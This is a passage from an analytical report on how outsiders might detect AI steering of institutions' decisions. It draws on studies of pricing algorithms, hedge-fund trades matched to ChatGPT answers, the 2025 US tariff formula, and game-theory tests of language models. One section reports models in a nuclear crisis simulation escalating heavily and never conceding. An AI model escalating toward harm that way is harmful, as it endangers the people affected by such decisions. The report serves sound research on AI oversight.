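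Economists have used related methods to study online shops. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) documents retailers whose technology lets them change prices more often and respond to rivals automatically. *They Are Among Us* analyses more than 10 million hourly observations of non-prescription medicines in Germany. It finds that retailers with more advanced pricing technology charged a larger premium for allergy medicines over painkillers than other retailers did. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) used the way sellers' prices on Amazon move together to estimate how common algorithms are in each product category. Their measure does not label individual sellers, so an investigator cannot use it to determine whether a particular company uses an algorithm.

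### Using an algorithm without obeying it

Even if every label in the German study were right, the software might be setting prices but not strategy. A station's owner can choose the software's goal, such as keeping market share, and impose limits, such as a minimum price. One supplier says that 80–90% of owners keep the default settings. At those stations, the supplier may in effect have chosen the goal. An outsider who sees only prices cannot tell whether an owner chose a setting deliberately or left it at the default.

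People can also adopt an algorithm and then ignore it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory test of this with 300 participants, who played in pairs as competing firms. In each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The firm with the lower price sold to all 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4, and firms with the same price split the customers. The two firms would make the most money together if both charged 4, but either could make more in a single round by dropping to 3.

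The researchers offered 200 of the participants an algorithm that had learned through simulated play to keep prices high. It starts at a price of 4, drops to 1 if the rival undercuts it, and returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1. Half of these participants could use the algorithm only by letting it set every price for a whole game. The other half received its prices as recommendations and could override them in any round.

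Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and the group, and more did so when they could override it. Those who could override it often did. When it recommended 4, they followed the recommendation 50–79% of the time, depending on the game, and when it recommended 1, they charged more 32–43% of the time. By the last game, prices in both groups were lower than among the 100 participants who had no algorithm, even though two copies of the algorithm playing each other would have kept prices at 4. An observer who knew only that these people had adopted a price-raising algorithm would have wrongly predicted higher prices.

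The experiment also tested whether people could detect the algorithm. After each game, participants estimated the probability that their rival had used it, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. When users had to delegate fully, the average estimate was 80.6% if the rival had used the algorithm and 38% if not. When users could override it, the averages were 59% and 46.4%, so the gap shrank from about 43 percentage points to 13.

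Part of that fall reflects weaker steering, since people who override an algorithm are less subject to it. But the participants had advantages that outsiders usually lack. They had practised against the same algorithm, saw every price their rival set, and could undercut the rival once to see whether it reacted as the algorithm would. They could still barely recognise the algorithm when its users sometimes overruled it, so outsiders will probably struggle to recognise an AI system whose recommendations a board sometimes amends.

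### Decisions that wait for a meeting

The coastal agency's system might recommend retreat ten minutes after the erosion survey arrives, but the board still has to meet, the law may require a public consultation, and funding isn't available until the next budget. The slowest of these steps determines the date of the announcement. If staff who used to debate the options for a month began approving the system's summary in an hour, the announcement could still come out on the same day as before.

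Over three years, a structural break test would also have data on only twelve strategic decisions, compared with more than 6,500 price changes at a petrol station that makes six a day. If the agency did start making decisions faster, that might only be because its staff were using a language model to write up their reasons.

Some strategic decisions, such as a fund's decision to abandon a market or a ministry's response to a crisis, have no fixed schedule. Their timing can at least show how much time there was for independent judgement. If a minister receives forty major recommendations at noon and has signed them all by one o'clock, she spent an average of at most ninety seconds on each. Unless she had studied them beforehand, she was probably ratifying someone's advice. But the timing doesn't show whether the advice came from an AI system or from officials she trusts.

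### Timing the response to an event

An investigator can learn more by measuring the delay between an unexpected event and a response that depends on its details. Suppose an outside laboratory publishes a 900-page erosion survey that nobody at the agency has seen. Ninety minutes later, the agency publishes a revised plan that uses measurements from throughout the survey. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, one person would need 25 hours to read it. Twenty people could read it in 75 minutes, leaving only 15 minutes to compare notes, agree on a plan and write it. Software almost certainly did much of the reading, and the staff had little time to question its output.

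The German petrol study tested a simple measure related to this one. Crude oil prices and the weather are outside a petrol station's control, so a sudden change in how the station responds to them is more informative than a change in how often it updates its prices. But the study measured how strongly prices responded rather than how quickly, and the economists had no list of stations known to use pricing software to check their results against. A petrol station can also respond by changing one number, whereas a coastal agency may need legal advice and a vote.

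For strategic decisions, the investigator would first have to rule out that staff had prepared the response in advance. The agency might have received an early copy of the survey, or drafted plans for several possible results and published the one that fitted. A response that uses an unexpected detail is better evidence than one that announces a general direction, because staff could not have written the detailed response beforehand.

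Outsiders could also compare how long the agency takes to respond to documents of different lengths. People usually take longer to read a 900-page survey than a 20-page one, while software can summarise either in minutes. If the agency's delays used to grow with the length of the documents but no longer do, software has probably taken over some of the reading. The evidence would be stronger if the old pattern returned whenever the AI supplier had an outage. The agency could hide the change by delaying publication, since outsiders couldn't tell from the date whether a plan took two minutes or three weeks to write.

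## Comparing the institution's choices with what a model would advise

A plan published ninety minutes after a 900-page survey suggests that software read the survey, but not that the institution followed the software's advice. An investigator can test for that by model comparison: giving an AI model the information the institution had and checking whether the institution's choices match the model's output. For the Coastal Defence Agency, the investigator would give a model the erosion surveys and cost estimates and ask it what to do about the eastern shore.

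If the model also recommends retreat, the match proves little, because the agency's staff might have reached the same conclusion on their own. The method needs many choices to compare, ideally including some from before the institution could have used AI. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients, provide both.

### Inferring AI use from hedge funds' trades

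Large investment managers in the United States must report their shareholdings every quarter. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these reports to estimate how many hedge funds relied on ChatGPT. They studied 644 hedge fund companies from the start of 2016 to September 2024.

They began with earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts and investors. They gave ChatGPT the transcript of each call and asked 14 questions about what the company expected over the next quarter. The topics included the US and world economies, the company's industry, and its own revenue, wages, prices, investment and employment. Each answer became a score between −1, for an expected decrease, and 1, for an expected increase.

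For every fund company in every quarter, the economists then ran two regressions. A regression finds the weights on a set of variables that best fit an outcome, which here was the percentage change in the fund's holding of each stock:

change in holding = γX + ε

change in holding = βG + γX + ε

X stands for five financial variables: the company's market value, the ratio of its book value to its market value, its return on assets, its stock return, and the change in analysts' recommendations. G stands for the 14 ChatGPT scores, β and γ are the weights, and ε is whatever the regression leaves unexplained. Analysts listen to earnings calls too, so including their recommendations helps remove information that a fund could have obtained without ChatGPT.

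A regression's R² is the share of the variation in a fund's trades that the regression explains. Sheng and colleagues defined a fund's reliance on AI as the R² of the regression with the ChatGPT scores minus the R² of the one without them.

Adding variables raises R² even if they are random numbers. Suppose a fund trades 50 stocks and neither the financial variables nor the scores have anything to do with its choices. On average, the five financial variables will still explain about 10% of the variation, and all 19 variables will explain about 39%. The fund's reliance would then be 0.29, even if nobody there had heard of ChatGPT. An F-test allows for this:

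F = [(R²₂ − R²₁) / 14] / [(1 − R²₂) / (n − 20)].

Here R²₁ is the figure without the scores, R²₂ is the figure with them, and n is the number of stocks. The 20 comes from the weights on the 19 variables plus a constant. For the fund with 50 stocks, F is 1, which is typical of chance. If a fund that traded 200 stocks had the same two R² figures, F would be 6, well above the threshold of roughly 2.2 for significance at the 1% level. The economists classed a fund as an AI adopter in any quarter when its F passed that threshold.

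Before 2021, about 3% of funds passed. Chance alone would produce 1%, and the economists attribute the other two points to funds whose strategies happened to resemble ChatGPT's answers. The share that passed reached 23% at the end of 2022. They subtract those two points as false positives and estimate that 21% of funds had adopted generative AI by then, and that the share rose to over 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024. Subtracting all three points would hardly change the result.

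### Asking the managers

The German petrol study had no list of known software users to check its labels against. Sheng and colleagues made a partial list of generative AI users by surveying hedge fund managers in 2025 with a market research firm. Of the 644 companies, 33 (about 5%) took part, and 70% of those said they used generative AI for investing. The managers also said when they had started using it.

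| Period | Adopters according to the trades | Adopters according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 2% | 6% |
| End of 2022 | 21% | 21% |
| 2023 | 40% | 33% |
| 2024 | 60% | 63% |

The agreement is close, but the survey covered only 33 funds, and its 21% for 2022 represents seven of them. Even if the 33 had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere between 11% and 38%. Half of them managed more than $10 billion, and funds that use AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it.

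Matching totals also don't show that the test flags the right funds, since a test that flagged the wrong 21% would match just as well. The economists therefore checked whether a surveyed fund's reliance was higher once it had adopted AI, and found that it was higher by 0.034 after adjusting for the fund's size, age, turnover, risk and past returns. That difference is statistically significant (t = 2.09) but small compared with the measure's standard deviation of 0.218 across all funds and quarters. The measure can therefore separate users from non-users on average but is a poor guide to any particular fund.

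### Goyal's objections

Amit Goyal discussed an earlier version of the study at a finance conference in May 2025. His comments, also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Goyal 2025), called the idea clever but questioned the measure. Adding variables to a regression mechanically raises R², so every fund has a positive reliance score in every quarter, including those before ChatGPT existed. The average score over the whole period was 0.26, which chance alone would produce if each fund traded about 55 stocks.

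The F-test deals with this problem for the adoption figures, but Sheng and colleagues use the raw score for most of their work on returns, including their finding that funds with higher reliance earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher after ChatGPT's arrival. Goyal recommended replacing the score with an indicator of whether the rise in R² was significant. The August 2025 version of the study includes a test like this, which compares early adopters with other funds and finds broadly similar results.

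The measure also ignores direction. A fund that sold whenever ChatGPT's answers were optimistic would score as highly as one that bought, so Goyal suggested counting only funds that traded in the same direction as the answers. The study does find that trades agreeing with ChatGPT had an average quarterly return of 2.57%, compared with 0.35% for trades that didn't. But it infers ChatGPT's "recommendation" from a regression fitted to each fund's own trades. If a fund usually sells on optimistic answers, the regression treats an optimistic answer as advice to sell, so the comparison doesn't answer Goyal's objection.

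Two points favour the measure. First, some of the questions have no obviously correct direction. Higher wages, for example, could mean rising costs or a growing business. Second, a fund that always did the opposite of what ChatGPT suggested would still be steered in the counterfactual sense, because different output would have led to different trades.

Goyal's remaining objection applies to any use of model comparison, because a skilled institution should agree with a good model whether or not it uses one. Other research has found that ChatGPT predicts stock returns well, and at least some hedge funds do too. If both would have made good predictions in December 2017, the funds' trades that month should resemble ChatGPT's answers, even though no fund could have used ChatGPT then.

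### Why the break in 2022 matters

Hardly any funds passed the F-test in 2017, although many should have if skill alone made funds agree with ChatGPT. Goyal found this puzzling and suggested that either ChatGPT or the funds must have been worse at predicting in those years than he had assumed. The low figure is useful for detecting AI use, however, because it gives outsiders an estimate of the human baseline, which they usually lack. Before ChatGPT existed, funds rarely traded in line with its answers, so a sudden rise in agreement needs a cause that began in 2022.

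Hindsight probably doesn't explain the rise. The training data for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, ended in September 2021, so the model might have drawn on later news about a company when given its earnings call from 2018. That should have made its answers agree more with skilled funds' trades in the early years than after 2021, but the study found the reverse.

US stock prices also fell sharply in 2022, and funds worried about inflation might have started to trade on wages, input prices and the cost of capital, all of which the 14 questions cover. But the proportion of flagged funds kept growing in 2023 and 2024, when the market rose by more than 20% a year, so a response to one bad year is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

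The exact timing is harder to explain. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the 23% figure is a four-quarter average. If it covers the four quarters of 2022, most of the underlying trades came before the launch. Sheng and colleagues note that programmers had access to the first GPT-3.5 model from March 2022. Five of the 33 surveyed funds said they had started using generative AI that year, but it would be surprising if a fifth of the industry had been using an unfamiliar programming tool to trade within months.

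Later entrants provide no such break. A fund founded in 2024 has no trades from before ChatGPT, so nobody can check whether its managers would have agreed with the model anyway. An older fund that adopts AI in 2026 has a record from before ChatGPT, but AI has already influenced the recent part. Its managers may have read analysts' reports written with AI and reacted to prices that other funds' AI-assisted trades had moved. Their agreement with a model may then rise only slightly when they start using one themselves. Goyal's objection therefore applies fully to these funds, and to any ministry or agency set up with AI systems already in place.

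### From trades to strategy

The study measures funds' use of AI more directly than it measures whether AI steers them. A fund's trades could follow ChatGPT's answers even if its analysts had the model summarise earnings calls and then judged each stock themselves. In the survey, 91% of the funds that used generative AI used it to process data or text, 65% used it to improve investment decisions or strategies, and just over half said it had a moderate or significant influence on their decisions.

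Individual trades are also closer to routine operations than to strategy, which for a fund means choosing its markets, its level of risk and the kinds of evidence it trusts. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) used regulatory disclosures, employment data and funds' strategy descriptions to look for funds in which AI drives the investing. According to NBER's summary of their work, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds held only about 1.2–1.4% of US hedge fund assets between 2022 and 2024. A share of assets isn't directly comparable with a share of companies, but that figure is so far below 60% that most of the flagged funds were probably using AI within strategies that people had chosen.

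### One match: the US tariff formula

A prominent attempt to detect AI behind a strategic decision relied on a single match between the decision and a model's advice. On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, which the White House presented as a response to those countries' own trade barriers. Confino (2025) reported in *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math* that the rates in fact came from a simple formula, which the journalist James Surowiecki had worked out. Each country's rate was the US trade deficit in goods with that country, divided by US imports from it and then halved, with a minimum of 10%.

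Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* gives US exports to Cambodia as $321.6 million and imports as $12.7 billion. The deficit is therefore about 97% of imports, and half of that, rounded up, is the announced tariff of 49%. The White House objected to Surowiecki's account and published a formula with Greek letters. The formula had two extra terms, but officials had set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so cancel out.

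People soon noticed that chatbots would propose much the same tariff formula. TMZ's *Theories Swirl White House Used A.I. to Calculate Newest Tariffs* (2025) reproduces a post by Rohit Krishnan, who reported that two OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and xAI's Grok all gave the same answer when asked how to impose tariffs easily. According to Fortune (2025), The Verge reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok produced versions of the formula "with remarkable consistency". Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* describes a similar ChatGPT test by Jordan Fish, who posts as Cobie. It also quotes Wojtek Kopczuk, an economics journal editor, who responded "Confirmed, ChatGPT".

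These tests confirmed that chatbots could produce the formula, but the people who wrote the prompts already knew what they were looking for. In the posts that The Verge followed up, users asked chatbots for an "easy" way to fix trade deficits and give the US "an even playing field". Computing asked how to pick tariff rates with respect to the trade deficit and requested "a specific calculation". Fish's prompt set a 10% minimum. A prompt that specifies a tariff, a deficit and a simple calculation leaves few possible answers. The chatbots also added warnings, including one from Grok that such a formula could provoke retaliation or raise costs for US consumers. Someone who asked an open question about whether to adopt the policy might have received different advice.

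#### What officials said

Four days after the announcement, a television interviewer asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why the tariff list included uninhabited islands, then asked, "Did you use AI to generate this?" Lutnick replied "No. No," according to The Hill's *Lutnick says Trump tariffs on uninhabited islands prevent other countries from using*. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs* reports this as a denial that the administration used AI to assemble the list. The formula could still have come from a different source than the list, and Lutnick might not have known that source.

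Officials did not agree on who had devised the tariff formula. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, reports that the White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers. The council's chairman, Stephen Miran, said that "someone else in the administration" had suggested it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, pointed to the US Trade Representative, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied any involvement.

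The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), based on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports that aides from several agencies spent weeks preparing a menu of options. Many were more sophisticated than the simple formula Trump personally chose. The newspaper could not establish who had proposed the formula, but noted that it resembled a method the trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) reports that Navarro had urged either a flat 25% tariff or a "reciprocal" formula based on trade deficits. Do (2026), in *Trump finalized reciprocal tariff rates moments before announcement using back-of-envelope math*, summarises a later book by two New York Times reporters, which says that Trump worked out the rates with Navarro.

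#### Who had the idea first

The idea of basing tariffs on trade deficits with individual countries is older than chatbots. In *The Scaled Tariff*, Richman, Richman and Richman (2011) proposed a tariff designed to balance trade. In February 2017, in *Paul Ryan's Border Adjustment Tax vs. Donald Trump's Targeted Tariffs*, they urged Trump to adopt it and described it as a tariff that would vary for a single country. A pseudonymous blogger, Tree of Woe, traces the 2025 formula in *Balanced Trade* to a book that the three published in 2014. Resemblance to a book is no more proof of the formula's origin than resemblance to a chatbot's answer, but these proposals show that people could reach the general idea without AI.

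Gizmodo points out that chatbots imitate text that appears often online, which would include arguments about trade deficits. An official might have asked a chatbot for a formula. The official and the chatbot might also have both drawn on the same earlier proposals, or both arrived at the simplest calculation that turns a deficit into a percentage. Any of these would produce the match that commentators found. Under the mixture formula, one match is compatible with any share of AI control from zero to 100%.

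Commentators could have learned more by asking people without access to a chatbot the same question. If most of them had also divided the deficit by imports, the match would be almost no evidence of AI use. A match on an unusual detail would have been more informative. AEI argues that the 0.25 in the official formula was a mistake and should have been about 0.95, which would have reduced the highest tariffs from nearly 50% to under 14%. If chatbots had made the same mistake before the White House published it, coincidence would be a less convincing explanation.

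Even proof that an aide had used a chatbot would not show that the chatbot steered the decision. By the Washington Post's account, Trump chose the deficit-based formula over other options. If Navarro would have presented such a formula to him anyway, a different answer from the chatbot would not have changed the tariffs.

### What the method needs

An investigator needs the version of the model that the institution used at the time. Sheng and colleagues used ChatGPT and argued that it could stand in for other models whose answers are correlated with it. Krishnan's test suggests that such correlations can be strong, but this also means that a match can't show which supplier's model the institution used. Customised systems are more difficult to check, and about 15% of the surveyed funds had adapted or trained generative models of their own. If the coastal director has told the agency's system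 to favour relocation, a public model without that instruction might recommend higher walls, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the agency had ignored its AI system.

The investigator also has to choose the prompts before looking at the decisions. Sheng and colleagues took their 14 questions from earlier research and asked each one about every company. Their regressions fitted weights to each fund's trades, but the F-test accounts for this fitting. No test accounted for the freedom people had to try different prompts on the tariff formula. For the coastal agency, an investigator could write several neutral prompts that mention neither retreat nor walls, run each many times, and report how often the model recommended each option.

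The model should have the information that the institution had, and nothing later. Earnings calls are public, so the economists could give ChatGPT the same transcripts that the funds had. Their main results on returns held when they added company filings and newspaper articles. But a coastal agency may rely on unpublished surveys or a private warning from the treasury, which could change a model's recommendation. A model that was trained after the agency's announcement, or that can search the web, may simply repeat the announced decision. An investigator can avoid this by running a model as soon as the relevant documents appear and storing its answers before the agency announces anything.

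Finally, the method needs many comparable decisions. The F-test in the hedge fund study can be calculated only for a fund that trades more than 20 stocks in a quarter, and the coastal agency would need more than five years to make that many strategic decisions. The investigator could simplify the test by recording only whether each decision matched the model's recommendation, but would still need the human baseline.

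Pooling decisions from many institutions would give a larger sample. Sixty coastal agencies that each make four strategic decisions a year would provide 240 a year. The agencies are less comparable than hedge funds, which can all buy the same shares, because each agency has its own coastal geology, budget and politics. If their choices began matching a model's advice much more often soon after the model's release, some agencies had probably started to follow it, but the pooled figures would not show which ones.

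## Judging consistency, strategic style and similarity between institutions

Model comparison requires the right model and the documents the institution had. An investigator without them can still look for signs of steering in the institution's choices. AI steering might make these choices unusually consistent, give them the style of a particular model, or make them resemble those of other institutions that use the same system.

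### Consistency

Economists measure consistency with revealed-preference tests, which check whether a set of choices fits some stable ranking of the options, even if that ranking isn't sensible.

Suppose the Coastal Defence Agency spends $20 million a year on building walls and moving streets inland, and the prices of the two change.

| Year | Wall, per km | Moving one street | The agency's choice | What the other year's choice would have cost |
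|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $1 million | 8 km of wall, 4 streets | $16 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $2 million | 4 km of wall, 8 streets | $16 million |

In year 1 the agency could have bought the year 2 plan and kept $4 million, so it apparently preferred 8 km and 4 streets to 4 km and 8 streets. In year 2 it could have bought the year 1 plan and kept $4 million, so it apparently had the opposite preference. No stable ranking allows both preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices like these fits a stable ranking exactly when it contains no such contradiction, either between two choices or through a longer chain.

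The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 if there are no contradictions and falls as they become more costly. The agency's contradiction disappears if we count a plan as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the agency scores 0.8.

Language models score very well on consistency. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates. When the choices involved risk, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, and two smaller models averaged 0.953 and 0.980. People in comparable experiments average between 0.881 and 0.980. When the choices involved sharing with someone else, the models averaged 0.968 to 0.999, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 for people.

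The gap between models' and people's consistency scores is real but small, and a high score is weak evidence of whether a model or a person made a particular set of choices. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from a person, and checked which was more typical of people. For each of the four models, the model's score was at least as typical as the person's in more than half of the comparisons. Many people are also almost perfectly consistent, so a near-perfect score isn't unusual among people.

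In a later study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested more models and found a more specific weakness. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, but reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse than the others, could change how strongly a model favoured one. These effects changed the model's choice only when two options were nearly tied. An investigator could check whether the coastal agency tends to pick the option its consultation papers list first, but people are prone to the same bias.

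Instructions may also affect consistency. Wang and colleagues found that assigning a model a role, such as mathematician, did not change its score. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent. If Wen is right, simply assigning a role to an agency's AI system could remove the consistency signature.

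Institutions run by people have their own reasons to be consistent. A rule such as "protect the most homes per dollar" produces a stable ranking whether a clerk or a computer applies it. Committees often work from written criteria and precedents, and lawyers warn them against treating similar cases differently. Inconsistency can also lose an institution money in markets. If a fund prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can repeatedly charge it a small fee to swap around the cycle, which economists call a money pump. However, a committee that decides by majority vote can be less consistent than its members. If three members rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

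The test also needs data that could reveal a contradiction. If prices stay the same and the coastal agency has a larger budget each year and spends all of it, it could never have afforded a later year's plan in an earlier year, so it would score 1 however erratic its choices were. When an agency does contradict itself, there may be an ordinary cause, such as a new minister or a new survey of the shore.

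#### Abrupt changes

Language models also tend to switch abruptly from one option to another. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave models a choice that real call-centre applicants had faced, between an ordinary office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. The share of applicants who chose each job shifted gradually as the difference in pay changed, but most models picked one job up to a certain difference and the other beyond it.

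The human curve is gradual mainly because people value working from home differently. A single agency with a fixed view of what a house is worth would switch from walls to retreat as abruptly as a language model would, so an abrupt switch could be a signature of AI only across many institutions. Newer AI systems may not switch abruptly at all. Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text, and the four strongest reproduced the gradual human curve better than any of the language models did.

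### Strategic style

A model could also have a recognisable way of acting when several strategies are defensible. Researchers have mostly looked for this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of a typical version, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

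*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's "strategic fingerprint" as how often it cooperates after each possible result of the previous round. In a tournament between three suppliers' models, the fingerprints were:

| Supplier | After both cooperated | After only the rival defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
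| Anthropic | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Google | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The three are almost identical until one side defects, so an outsider would learn little from watching a ministry whose partners all keep their promises.

#### New versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found much larger differences. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the last round of a ten-round game, when the rival can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never did. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in that round. An investigator could likewise check how an institution treats a partner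 it will never deal with again.

These styles changed a great deal between versions, though. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The Anthropic model in the 2025 tournament was the most forgiving of the three, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a rival defected. The two studies used different formats, which may explain part of that difference. Even so, an investigator who learned Anthropic's style in 2025 would have been looking for the wrong behaviour a year later.

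#### New prompts

Changing the prompt can affect strategy as much as changing the model. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the language of the prompt affected strategy more than the choice of model did. Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection in every model, while English and Chinese prompts made models more likely to repeat a move that had worked and change one that hadn't. Affonso planned to test different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run those tests at scale.

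Crisis simulations come closer to strategy, and in one study a model played very differently when it faced a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Payne scored their actions on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most escalatory action had a median score of 175, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, the median was 900 and it won six out of eight. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. But someone who had studied GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline would not have recognised its play under one, and opponents that expected the same restraint lost.

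None of the three models, with or without deadlines, ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. If human leaders would concede fairly often in the same games, never conceding would be a promising sign that an AI was steering strategy. Payne had no human players for comparison, but cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

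### Whether people can recognise an AI system's choices

In the early days of ChatGPT, people were bad at telling its decisions from a person's. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 647 raters pairs of decisions from five simple games. One decision in each pair came from a person and the other from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and raters earned a bonus for picking out ChatGPT's. They beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time, because ChatGPT always cooperated and people sometimes didn't. They did worse than chance in a game where players tried to pick the same planet from a list. When raters could also read a short written reason for each decision, they beat chance in every game except the planet game.

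That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but single decisions are still hard to judge. Based on Affonso's figures and the formula for the best possible test, an observer who saw one choice could correctly tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a person had made it about 67% of the time. For GPT-4.1 Mini, which cooperated 38.5% of the time, the observer would be right about 51% of the time. These estimates are rough because the human cooperation rate comes from one-round games and the models' rates come mostly from repeated ones.

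A longer record should help, and the board game Diplomacy provides one. Seven players negotiate in private, make and break alliances, and compete for territory. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and, according to Forbes, passed as a human player. Meta asked Cicero's opponents only afterwards whether any player had been a computer.

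In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with players who knew that a computer was taking part. Over 24 games, these players guessed which opponents were Cicero. Their F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of Cicero's seats that the player caught, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. The researchers concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know it might be there.

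The evidence is weaker than it looks. Cicero held about four of the other six seats in a typical game, so a player who accused everyone would score about 0.8 on the usual version of this measure. Players may have become more suspicious without becoming much better at telling Cicero from people. They also misjudged how it differed from people, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies and 7.1% of people's, although Cicero broke its commitments less often. Because players could read Cicero's messages, the game doesn't show whether they could have identified Cicero from its moves alone.

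In the newer pricing experiment, too, people could barely recognise an algorithm once its users were free to override it.

Experts may notice moves that ordinary observers would miss. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra describes Diplodocus, a Meta system that played a version of the game without messages. It often gave up areas that human players would consider vital to push into areas that were easier to defend. A coastal engineer could see a similar trade in the coastal agency's retreat from the eastern shore. But Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, was explaining the play of a known AI system, which is much easier than picking one out among human players. Unusual moves also lose their value as evidence once people learn from them, as Go players did.

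### The search for chief executives' styles

Economists have studied a similar problem for two decades, asking whether outsiders can detect one person's influence on a company's decisions. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers as they moved between companies. If a company borrows unusually heavily while one executive runs it, and her next company starts to borrow heavily after she arrives, it is natural to conclude that she likes debt. Bertrand and Schoar estimated such an effect for each manager and found that these effects explained a significant part of the differences in companies' investment, financing and organisation.

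The same pattern would appear if the second company had already decided to borrow more and hired her to do it. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at cases where a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the company's policies, such as death. Policy did not change unusually often when a new executive took over, as it should have if executives impose their own styles. After departures connected to the company's situation, policy did change unusually sharply, and more so when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues took this as a sign that executives can matter, but that boards choose them with the change in mind.

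An AI system raises the same problem. An agency that has decided to cut costs may buy a system to help, and its policy will change soon after the system arrives. An outsider could easily credit the system with a decision that the director had already made.

The statistics can also mislead. *Managers with and without Style* argues that the standard F-tests are unsuitable for identifying managers' styles. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to reproduce the original study and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly shuffled managers' periods at their companies and reran the analysis. The shuffled data gave results about as strong as the real data. A likely reason is that a company's debt and research spending change slowly, so any run of years tends to differ from the years around it, whoever is in charge.

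An investigator who finds that institutions with the same AI supplier share a "house style" should run the same check, randomly reassigning suppliers to institutions. If the house styles that result are just as strong, the finding is no evidence that suppliers shape style. Economists still disagree about how much executives matter, even though executives' names are public and companies publish far more comparable data than most ministries do. Claims about an unnamed AI system's style deserve at least as much caution.

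### Similarity between institutions

If many institutions consult the same model, its habits can push them in the same direction. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they studied avoided risk, but to degrees that differed between AI companies. Funds that use one company's model might therefore all lean towards safer investments than funds that use another's. Institutions that share a model may also differ less from one another. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that people's answers in economic games tend to form several distinct groups, while a language model's answers usually form a single group.

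To estimate how visible this could be, suppose sixty coastal agencies must each decide whether to adopt a new type of barrier. The same AI system gives them all the same advice, and is equally likely to recommend for or against adoption. Each agency follows the advice with probability w, and otherwise its staff decide independently, with even odds. The correlation between any two agencies' choices is then w², because their choices are linked only when both follow the system.

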